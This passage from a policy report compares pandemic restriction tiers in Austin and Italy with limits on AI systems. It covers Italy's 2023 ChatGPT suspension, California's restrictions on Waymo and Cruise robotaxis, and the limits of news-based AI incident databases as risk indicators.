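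The same order also lowered the occupancy limit for most businesses from 75% to 50% wherever COVID-19 patients filled more than 15% of hospital capacity for seven days in a row. The Austin area met that condition on 10 January 2021, 18 days after the city declared Stage 5 and two days before the ICU peak. The only limits that the state fully backed therefore came too late to have caused the decline in ICU patients.

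The city did try to impose its own limits on 29 December 2020, when Adler and the county's chief executive announced restrictions on restaurant dining over the New Year holiday. Governor Greg Abbott urged restaurants to stay open in defiance. Two lower courts let the restrictions stand, but the Texas Supreme Court blocked them on New Year's Day, The Texas Tribune (2021) reported. Abbott also barred local mask mandates in July 2021, and the court upheld that ban two years later, according to the Network for Public Health Law's case summary, *Abbott v. Harris County*.

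By the Delta wave, the stages were recommendations to individuals and did not change the rules for businesses, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health moves to Stage 4 COVID risk-based guidelines*. How well even the strictest stage worked therefore depended on how many people chose to follow it.

### What an AI regulator would need

To calculate the thresholds, Yang's team needed a cost for each stage, an estimate of its effect, an early indicator and a ceiling. An AI regulator could supply the costs most easily. Yang's team assumed that costs differed by a factor of ten between stages, and a regulator could make a similar assumption about the cost of capping or suspending a service.

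The effect of each stage is harder to know. Austin's estimates came from months when the city locked down, reopened and brought in masks. The provider of a hosted model could measure how much a cap reduces use, but harm might fall less than use does if the people causing it are the most determined users.

Hospital admissions were useful because they predicted ICU demand about six days ahead. Minor AI incidents or near misses might similarly predict serious incidents. A regulator would need a long record of both the minor and the serious events to find out.

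The largest gap is the ceiling on harm, since AI has no equivalent of a count of staffed beds. The calculation needs a ceiling because without one, the optimal policy is always to stay in blue.

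## Compliance: Italy's coloured zones and its ChatGPT suspension

Italy's restriction levels had the force of law, unlike Austin's alert stages, which ended as advice. Researchers used phone data to measure how far Italians complied and for how long. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority also took ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks.

The lockdown depended on millions of people changing their daily behaviour, while the ChatGPT order depended on one company obeying it. After the company did so, some users looked for a way round the block.

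### Yellow, orange and red

From 6 November 2020, Italy's Ministry of Health placed each of the country's 21 regions and autonomous provinces in a yellow, orange or red zone. It based the colours on a weekly assessment that combined 21 indicators of how fast the virus was spreading, how heavily it burdened hospitals and older people, and how well the region's monitoring was working (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021, *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities*).

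Yellow zones had a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and restaurants stopped table service at 6 p.m. Orange zones closed restaurants except for takeaway and banned travel to other municipalities and regions. In red zones, people had to stay at home all day and non-essential shops closed. All three levels made exceptions for work and health.

Manica's team compared Google's location data with levels from before the pandemic, and estimated R for the third week of the scheme.

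| Restrictions | Visits to shops, restaurants and leisure venues | Visits to workplaces | Time at home | R, 19–25 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National measures before the zones | −21% | −17% | +7% | n/a |
| Yellow | −30% | −23% | +11% | 0.95–1.02 |
| Orange | −47% | −28% | +15% | 0.80–0.93 |
| Red | −55% | −33% | +17% | 0.74–0.83 |

Even in red zones, visits to shops and leisure venues fell much less than in the first national lockdown, when they dropped by more than 75%. But R was below 1 in 85 of the 107 provinces by late November.

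The scheme achieved this even though the latest estimate of R at each assessment described the situation 14 days earlier. Manica and colleagues assume that a new colour takes another two weeks to have its full effect. A total delay of about four weeks rules out Casella's continuous steering. The delay was tolerable in orange and red zones because the restrictions there pushed R well below 1, so infections fell while officials waited for figures.

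The team also estimated that the zones prevented about 24,500 hospital admissions by 25 November, or 36% of the admissions expected without the zones. That figure assumes that R would otherwise have stayed at its level from the first days of November. It may be too high, since Italy had tightened national measures in late October and people may have become more careful as the wave grew.

### How fast compliance wore off

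*Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* (Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin, 2022) follows the zones until 30 May 2021. It uses daily Facebook data on how much people moved around and Google data on time spent at home in each region, leaving out the weeks around Christmas. Its model separates a trend that runs through the whole period from one that restarts whenever a region changes colour.

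Movement rose by 0.08 percentage points a day in every zone, and by a further 0.16 points a day in red zones. There was no clear extra rise in yellow or orange zones. Over two weeks, movement therefore rose by about 3 points in a red zone and about 1 point in a yellow zone.

Delussu and colleagues summarise this as compliance falling twice as fast in the strictest zones as in the least strict, but their coefficients give a ratio of about 3.3 in the Facebook data and 1.5 in the Google data. Either way, the extra decline is small compared with the effect of the zone itself. A red zone started with about 20 points less movement than a yellow one, and at these rates the difference would take four months to disappear. Adding separate trends for each colour barely improved the model, which explained 45.3% of the variation in movement without them and 45.4% with them.

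The slower trend across the whole period matters more for a long-running scheme. It added about 17 points to movement over nearly seven months, so by late May a newly imposed red zone reduced movement only slightly more than a yellow zone had in early November.

Fatigue may explain only part of that. The model has no term for the season, and people go out more in May than in November. Vaccination had also reached about 30% of the population by mid-May. Movement is an imperfect measure of disobedience too, because people in red zones were allowed to travel to work. Still, the results held when the team controlled for local cases, hospital admissions and intensive care admissions. Mobile-network records in *Mobility and Economic Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions in Italy* (2021) show a similar pattern, with movement falling sharply when a zone's rules tightened and then gradually rising again.

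### Whether fatigue was general

People in much of the world kept less distance from each other as 2020 went on, though they wore masks more. It is less certain whether strict rules lost their effect faster than looser ones. In a systematic review, *The effect of different COVID-19 public health restrictions on mobility*, visits to shops and leisure venues fell more over the first 30 days in countries with strict rules (19.7 points) than in countries with looser rules (14.8 points). After 45 days, visits had fallen less in the countries with strict rules (26.7 points against 31.4), but this difference was negligible in an analysis of data from six days after the restrictions began.

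Psychologists have measured weariness directly. In the surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany used in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, people with more fatigue reported following the advice less. An experiment with 1,584 people found that inducing fatigue lowered their intention to comply. Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed people in eight countries and found that fatigue rose with time and with the strictness of policy, as cited in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*.

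Other surveys found little decline in adherence. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study, questioned a cohort of 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022 and found that adherence was mostly stable. *The fading impact of lockdowns* cites Michie and other behavioural scientists, who saw little or no survey evidence of a sustained fall. People may overstate their compliance when asked, and phone records don't show why someone left home, so neither source settles how much of the extra movement was due to fatigue.

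For a feedback rule, the cause matters less than the fact that the same restriction level becomes less effective over time. One of the models from Manica's team puts R at 0.95 in yellow zones and 0.77 in red ones. If R changes in proportion to movement, the 20-point difference in movement between the zones accounts for the 0.18 difference in R. As a rough estimate, the 17-point drift would then raise R in a yellow zone from 0.95 to about 1.10, so infections would grow under a level that had previously contained them. This estimate leaves out new variants and vaccination, which also changed R over those months.

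When a measure becomes less effective, the system can partly correct for it, because rising infections turn more regions orange or red. This correction stops at red, because officials have no stricter level to impose. A weakening measure can also make thresholds like Austin's less reliable, because the modellers calculated them from a fixed estimate of each stage's effect.

### Caution without orders

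In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone records to count visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Visits fell by 60%, and much of the drop came before most stay-at-home orders were in force.

The two economists compared businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county boundary, where only one side had an order. On that comparison, orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 points. A simple comparison of places with and without an order in a given week suggests that orders roughly halved visits, but it is misleading because the virus was causing both the orders and the fear. Visits fell further where more local people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. When governments lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

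This method could understate the effect of orders. If an order in Illinois also frightened people across the river in Iowa, visits would fall together in both states and the comparison would not show the order's effect. Data on visits to businesses also leave out private gatherings. Even so, most of the decline in visits seems to have been voluntary.

The government tightens restrictions when its indicator rises. The public also becomes more cautious voluntarily in response to news of deaths and full hospitals, which adds a second feedback loop that officials did not design. Franco's model includes a loop of this kind, in which people become more careful as infections rise.

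The second loop can help, because frightened people may act days before a government does, but it also makes the official rule harder to set. In the earlier steering equation, with growth rate times delay at 0.5, the strength of the response has to lie between the growth rate λ and about 2.5λ. A government that chose 1.6λ would seem safe. If the public added its own response of strength λ after the same delay, the total would be 2.6λ and infections would swing ever more widely. Officials who attributed the whole decline to their orders would also expect too much from the next one.

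Orders can still be necessary when people are cautious voluntarily. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals their own benefit from avoiding infection. They leave out the harm of infecting others, so they take too few precautions, and restrictions can make up the shortfall.

### The order against ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, announced an order temporarily barring ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, from processing the data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It also cited a leak of users' data earlier that month and the lack of age checks.

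In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy by 1 April. In mid-April the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return, including a clearer explanation of how OpenAI used personal data, a way for people to object to that use, and age checks. OpenAI made a first set of changes, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April.

The Italian authority restricted ChatGPT because of legal objections and a single leak, and lifted the restriction after the company changed its practices. Neither decision was based on an incident rate. Requiring changes in practice has one advantage over waiting for incident counts to fall. Nobody uses a suspended service, so its count would be zero whether or not it was safe to restore.

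The ChatGPT block took about a day to carry out, while Italy's coloured zones took two weeks to reach their full effect. The block also did not weaken over time as the red zones did, because it required no daily effort from the public. OpenAI had customers to protect elsewhere in Europe and good reason to cooperate, but a general scheme would need penalties for firms that refused.

### Users who went round the block

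The block was based on location, so users could get around it by appearing to be in another country. A virtual private network (VPN) does this by sending traffic through a computer elsewhere. Tor, a volunteer-run network, also hides its users' locations.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries that had followed similar trends before the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than the comparison predicted, and the gap averaged 21 points over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are hard for firewalls to detect, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

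These figures show that people looked for a way round the block, but not how many found one, because the economists had no daily data on VPN use and a search index does not measure numbers of people. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices.

Someone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still used the same system with the same risks, but the provider's logs would place them in another country. If a regulator counted incidents by country, Italy's count would fall further than Italians' actual use. A provider could reduce this evasion by checking the country of a user's payment card or phone number, and a worldwide limit would remove the reason for it.

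### What the suspension did to programmers

The same economists used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to study how losing ChatGPT affected work. Their 2023 paper became known for a finding that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. The drop was in releases, or finished versions of software, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of those users published a release on a given day, and the group's total activity did not change.

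Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that analysis in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no overall effect on the amount or quality of output. Less experienced users became more productive and were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days after the ban. They also had more of their proposed changes accepted, and this result held up best after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Experienced users closed fewer reported problems, but that result was weaker.

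Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks that included the whole ban. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently.

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days was too short to detect the damage. But they also report similar results for the first week of the ban alone, so the length of the study cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also used different comparison countries, definitions of a novice and measures of output. It therefore remains uncertain how much the suspension affected output, and even whether novices' output rose or fell. A regulator that had to put a cost on each restriction level, as Austin's modellers did, would have little evidence to use. Figures from 2023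 would be a poor guide in any case, since programmers now hand far more of their work to AI.

### From one system to another

Users who cannot reach one AI system may switch to another, which is harder to prevent than VPN use. Italy's orange and red rules guarded against the equivalent by banning travel between regions, so nobody could legally leave a red zone to have lunch in a yellow one. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for such journeys in the United States and found that when an order took effect, customers did not travel further but switched to what was still open nearby, from restaurants to grocers and from "nonessential" shops to "essential" ones.

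People blocked from one online service can easily switch to any other that is still open. The two research teams disagree about what alternatives Italians had in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi's team gives European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, which would rule both out. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, remained available.

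Bonabi's team tested whether people had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. If many people had switched, the ban should have reduced output less in the first group. Output fell by 5.2% in supported languages and 8.5% in the others, a difference within the margin of error. The team concluded that there was no substantial switching, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest amount.

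An Italian who lost access to ChatGPT in late 2026 would have far more alternatives than in 2023. Several companies offer general-purpose models of similar ability, often with a free version. The best open-weight models are only some months behind. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and most other people can use them through firms that host them. The 2023 suspension is therefore weak evidence that users today would not switch to another model.

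Displacement could cancel the benefit of a limit. Suppose a service handles 10 million tasks a month and causes 3 incidents per million, or 30 in all. A cap halves its use, and 60% of the lost tasks move to a rival:

- If the rival has the same incident rate, the 3 million tasks that move cause 9 incidents there. The total is 24, a fall of 20% instead of 50%.
- If the rival causes 6 incidents per million, the same tasks cause 18. The total rises to 33, and the cap has done harm.

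In general, a cap increases harm when the share of tasks that move to a rival service, multiplied by the ratio of the rival's incident rate to the original service's, is greater than 1. If the rival is safer, moving tasks to it reduces harm.

A regulator that counted incidents only on the capped service would see 15 in both cases and conclude that harm had halved. If it used the rate instead, the indicator would stay at 3 per million and the regulator would never lift the cap. If instead the users most likely to cause harm left first, the service's rate would fall, and the regulator would loosen the limit while the harm continued elsewhere. The indicator would also have to cover the likely substitutes, which is hardest for privately run copies of open-weight models.

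Neither GitHub study measured what share of ChatGPT's Italian users stopped using chatbots, evaded the block or switched to a rival, or examined whether the privacy harms behind the order diminished. The suspension was brief and happened only once, so it doesn't show how users would respond to limits that were repeatedly imposed and lifted. Outages could supply some of the missing evidence. Rivals' traffic logs would show how many extra users arrive when a major chatbot fails for a few hours, although people who switch for an afternoon may behave differently from those facing a month without the service.

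## Robotaxis on California's roads

Waymo's robotaxi service in California is the closest working example of limits on an AI system that tighten after incidents and loosen later. Its driverless cars stopped using freeways in May 2026, returned in July and stopped again in November, both times after cars had driven into lanes closed for construction. Italy, by comparison, suspended and restored ChatGPT only once.

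Robotaxis are easier to control than most AI services. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its cars, knows how far they have driven and can keep them all off a particular type of road. Deciding what to count and when a limit can safely end has been harder.

### Cruise in 2023

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. Under its 2018 rules, it could respond to an unsafe company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It took such action against just two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing.

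A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A rounding error had made the self-driving system shut down, and the company corrected the code. By late 2022 the DMV had restored the company's permit, on the condition that a safety driver sat in the car.

The other was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which sets its own conditions for charging fares (CPUC, 2026), let Cruise run a paid service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to close the whole service, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

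Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of incidents, but each remaining car is as likely to fail as before. On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials the video but paused it before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

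Cruise's fleet fell by half after a run of incidents, then to zero after one severe crash and a dispute over disclosure. The DMV had no intermediate measures it could impose.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that let it limit how many cars a company runs each day, where and at what hours they drive, and on which types of road, at what speeds and in what weather. It can also require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it has dealt with the problem. California's system is something like Austin's stages but has no numerical triggers, and the DMV imposes limits when it judges that public safety requires them.

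The rules also slow a company's entry into the market. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also present a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

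Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to reveal frequent failures but not rare ones. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. At the human rate, a car would complete 50,000 miles without a crash about four times out of five.

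Companies now have to report their crashes and total miles, whether they are testing or carrying passengers. The DMV can use these figures to calculate a crash rate and to check incident databases built from press reports. Companies must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV previously learned of these only from social media and the news, although there could be many. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

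Companies must report hard braking, which comes close to counting near misses. The requirement covers roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more and defines hard braking as a deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s. It applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, so it leaves out cars in commercial service.

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought someone could have been hurt. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to hand over evidence against itself. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the notice carries no specified penalty.

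Restrictions can take effect quickly. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

### Waymo on and off the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo also used freeways, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The company responded by restricting freeway driving in Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

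On 18 May, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking a lane closure. The company's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time everywhere, according to a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), suggests that the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

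On 8 June, Waymo decided on a recall, which it could carry out by updating the software without sending cars to a garage. The update began on 16 June and covered 3,871 vehicles, according to a copy of the federal entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). On 29 July, about ten weeks after the pause began, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars were returning to freeways. Freeway service resumed first in Phoenix, and a spokesperson expected the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

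The failures resumed in the autumn. According to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. In one episode, on 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

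On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars had been able to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

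Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. On 30 November the company was still working on the fix, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV has given no date for a decision on reopening.

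### A kind of event as the trigger

Waymo's crash record would not have justified the order, and a rule tied to the rate of injury crashes would have left its cars on the freeway. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The entries into closed lanes caused no reported injuries.

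The DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from California freeways over one kind of near miss that kept happening. In its statement, printed in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV said the reason was "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones".

A trigger of this kind can catch a hazard that an overall crash rate hides. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles in a month has about 13 crashes, and that count varies by three or four through chance alone. One more crash would not stand out in the total, even if a car had hit a road crew at freeway speed.

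But the new reporting rules might have missed the pattern. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane and hits nothing seems to fit none of the categories that companies must report, unless a police officer sees it and issues a notice. A passenger's account of the May entries and a clip of the traffic break both spread widely online, so the DMV may still depend partly on social media to learn about this kind of failure.

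To set a numerical trigger, officials would have had to decide what counts as one incident. The 13 entries in the spring fell on only three days, since many cars ran the same software and met similar closures. A trigger of five a week would have gone off on 19 April if officials had counted cars, but never if they had counted days with at least one entry.

Delay does less damage here than in an epidemic. One car's mistake does not cause another's, so the entries have no reproduction number, and the harm from waiting grows only in proportion to the wait. In the autumn, Waymo's cars made 11 entries in 40 days, or about one every four days. At that rate, we would expect one or two more in the six days between the Burlingame entries and the DMV's order. There were three, all on 9 November. The count would also rise if Waymo added cars or opened more freeways, but far more slowly than infections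 that double every five days.

Restricting one region at a time works less well for robotaxis than it did for the virus, because a flaw in shared software can appear wherever the conditions that trigger it occur. Denmark's parish scheme relied on outbreaks peaking at different times in different places. Waymo's first restriction was also regional, and a month after the Phoenix entries, seven cars made the same kind of mistake near San Francisco.

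Restricting a type of road fits this failure better. The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo chose to extend the freeway limit to all its markets. The company had already limited its service by driving conditions in April. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits after a problem with flooded roads while it developed a remedy.

### Proving that a fix works

During a lockdown, hospitals keep admitting and counting patients. A falling count is evidence for ending the lockdown, because it means that fewer infected people remain to restart the outbreak. Like ChatGPT during its suspension, robotaxis kept off freeways produce no such evidence, so their count of freeway incidents is zero whether or not the flaw remains.

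Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. If the DMV finds that deficiencies remain, the restriction stays.

The earlier fix shows how hard this is to judge in advance. Waymo's cars made 13 known entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the software update, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it, so the update plainly did not remove the problem. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen somewhat, because the number of cars covered by the recalls had grown by 16% in between and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin.

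The same thing seems to have happened with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that all the affected cars had received software to stop them from driving past buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was in place.

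Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but these tests produce evidence slowly. If the old rate would be expected to produce three entries over a given amount of driving, having none is fairly strong evidence that the rate has fallen, because an unchanged rate would produce that result only 5% of the time. At the autumn rate, the full fleet would need about 11 days without an entry to provide this evidence. If test cars covered 2% of the fleet's former freeway mileage, they would need 18 months. Entries tend to come in clusters, so the time needed is even longer.

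Waymo could shorten the test by sending cars to known closures. If those cars encountered closures 50 times as often per mile as cars on ordinary trips, 11 days would again be enough. For this failure, the number of closures a fleet encounters measures exposure better than the total mileage the state collects.

If a specialist takes the wheel early during a test, the company can't find out what the car would have done. A planned visit to a closure may also lack the conditions that caused errors on ordinary trips, such as another hazard that the software was trying to avoid.

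The April rules allow a compromise in which a small part of the fleet returns to freeways without drivers. At a tenth of its former freeway mileage, Waymo would need about 110 days without an entry to reach the same standard of evidence. If the fix had failed, the cars would make about three entries in that time instead of thirty, and the DMV could stop the trial after the first. In July the company went from Phoenix to its other freeway markets much faster than that.

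Pony.ai could more easily prove that it had fixed its fault, because its engineers could identify the rounding error and correct it. The DMV still required a safety driver when it restored the permit. Waymo's failure involves how its software recognises a scene and weighs one hazard against another, and it may not be traceable to a single line of code.

### The cost of restricting safer cars

Taking robotaxis off freeways may put more people into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. By the insurance institute's figures, there are about 2.8 more crashes for every million miles driven by humans instead of Waymo. If those figures hold on freeways, a ban that prevents a few near misses could cause several crashes.

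These figures may not hold on freeways. Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only about six months before the May pause, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on other roads. Its advantage over human drivers also varies by city. The same institute found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

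Averages also go out of date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so they may now behave differently than they did for many of the miles being averaged. An update can introduce a hazard that hardly affects the average for months.

Whether the ban does more good than harm depends on the share of closed-lane entries that would end in a car hitting a worker, which nobody knows. Suppose the ban moves 2 million miles a month to human drivers and the average gap in crash rates applies. It would then cause about 5.6 extra crashes a month and prevent about eight entries. If hitting a worker is as bad as 20 ordinary crashes, the ban does more good than harm when more than about one entry in 30 would end in a worker being hit.

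None of the 24 known entries injured anyone, but they are too few to show whether the true share that cause injury is above or below one in 30. Even if the risk were one in 30, 24 entries would injure no one about 44% of the time.

Because the freeway order is narrow, it does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. A suspension like the one Cruise received would have stopped every Waymo ride in California, including those on streets where the evidence of safety is strongest. Under the freeway order, many passengers can still take a Waymo by a slower route, and only those who switch to a human driver add to the harm calculated above. The people most at risk from the failure are road workers, who did not choose to ride in a robotaxi and benefit little from its better average safety record.

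## AI incident databases read as disease surveillance

California can count robotaxi crashes because companies must report them. Most other AI systems have no comparable public record, so a regulator who wanted an indicator today would have to rely on databases built mainly from news stories. Two papers from 2026 treat these databases the way epidemiologists treat patchy reports of disease. Both conclude that a raw count cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. One proposes that experts interpret the counts, and the other proposes estimating harm and use separately.

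### How a news story becomes a count

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database with articles, court filings and social media posts. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to attach every article about an event to a single entry, so ten stories about one crash count as one incident. The database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true. It includes a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Editors may also keep one entry for a whole scam campaign and others for its individual episodes, so the incident count depends partly on their choices.

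The OECD's monitor automatically sorts events reported in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day passes on events related to AI, and language models classify them as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The system adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. News coverage of a lawsuit months after a death can therefore raise the count again.

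In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 entries. Those dated 1 December include a forecast of collapsing asset prices and a plan for a data centre in orbit, both classed as hazards. One entry classed as an incident covers both a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network and a real breach of Canadian government systems. The breach also appears to have a separate entry.

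### Three quantities in one number

Even a database without duplicates would mix three things together:

reported incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot becomes half as likely to fail each time it is used, while its use triples and journalists become twice as likely to cover each failure. Reported incidents then triple (0.5 × 3 × 2), and a rule based on the count would tighten restrictions even though the chatbot had become safer.

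Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be reported than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and other slow harms rarely produce an event that anyone reports. News-based databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

If a database always captures one harm in a hundred, a doubling of harm still appears as a doubling, but the trend can mislead when that share changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database captures a larger share of incidents when public interest in AI rises, and a smaller share as AI failures become routine and stop being news. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the recent rise in reported incidents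 partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This proportion corrects for the amount of news coverage but not for how much AI is used, so a month of extra stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it without making any product safer.

### Six phases and three corrections

During the pandemic, health agencies with poor data often declared what phase an outbreak was in instead of estimating its exact size. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI incidents. It proposes six phases for each type of incident, with each phase matched to measures such as closer monitoring, mandatory reporting or audits.

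| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No reports so far, perhaps only because nobody has detected the harm |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is steady and high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work |

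The method is meant to correct incident counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention before a phase is assigned. It adjusts for exposure by dividing incidents by miles driven or a substitute measure of use. It adjusts for media attention by using Google searches to estimate how many incidents appear in the counts only because more people are looking.

The delay correction shows why recent figures are hard to use. Self-driving incidents took 170 days on average to appear in a report, but the fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days. A few incidents that take months or years to appear pull up the average. The correction scales up the counts for recent months according to how many incidents usually remain unreported. If only a fifth of a month's incidents are normally known by now, it multiplies the count by five, so a single stray report becomes five incidents. The latest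 month's figure is therefore the least reliable, although a trigger would depend on it most.

### The test against California's records

The method can be checked against California's mandatory collision reports, which Abraham's team compared with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The team gives the period as 85 months, but those dates span 74.

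The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database series by two months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

The team then assigned phases to each series separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance from how often each phase occurred. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

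kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news data were of almost no use for identifying the phase in the state's records.

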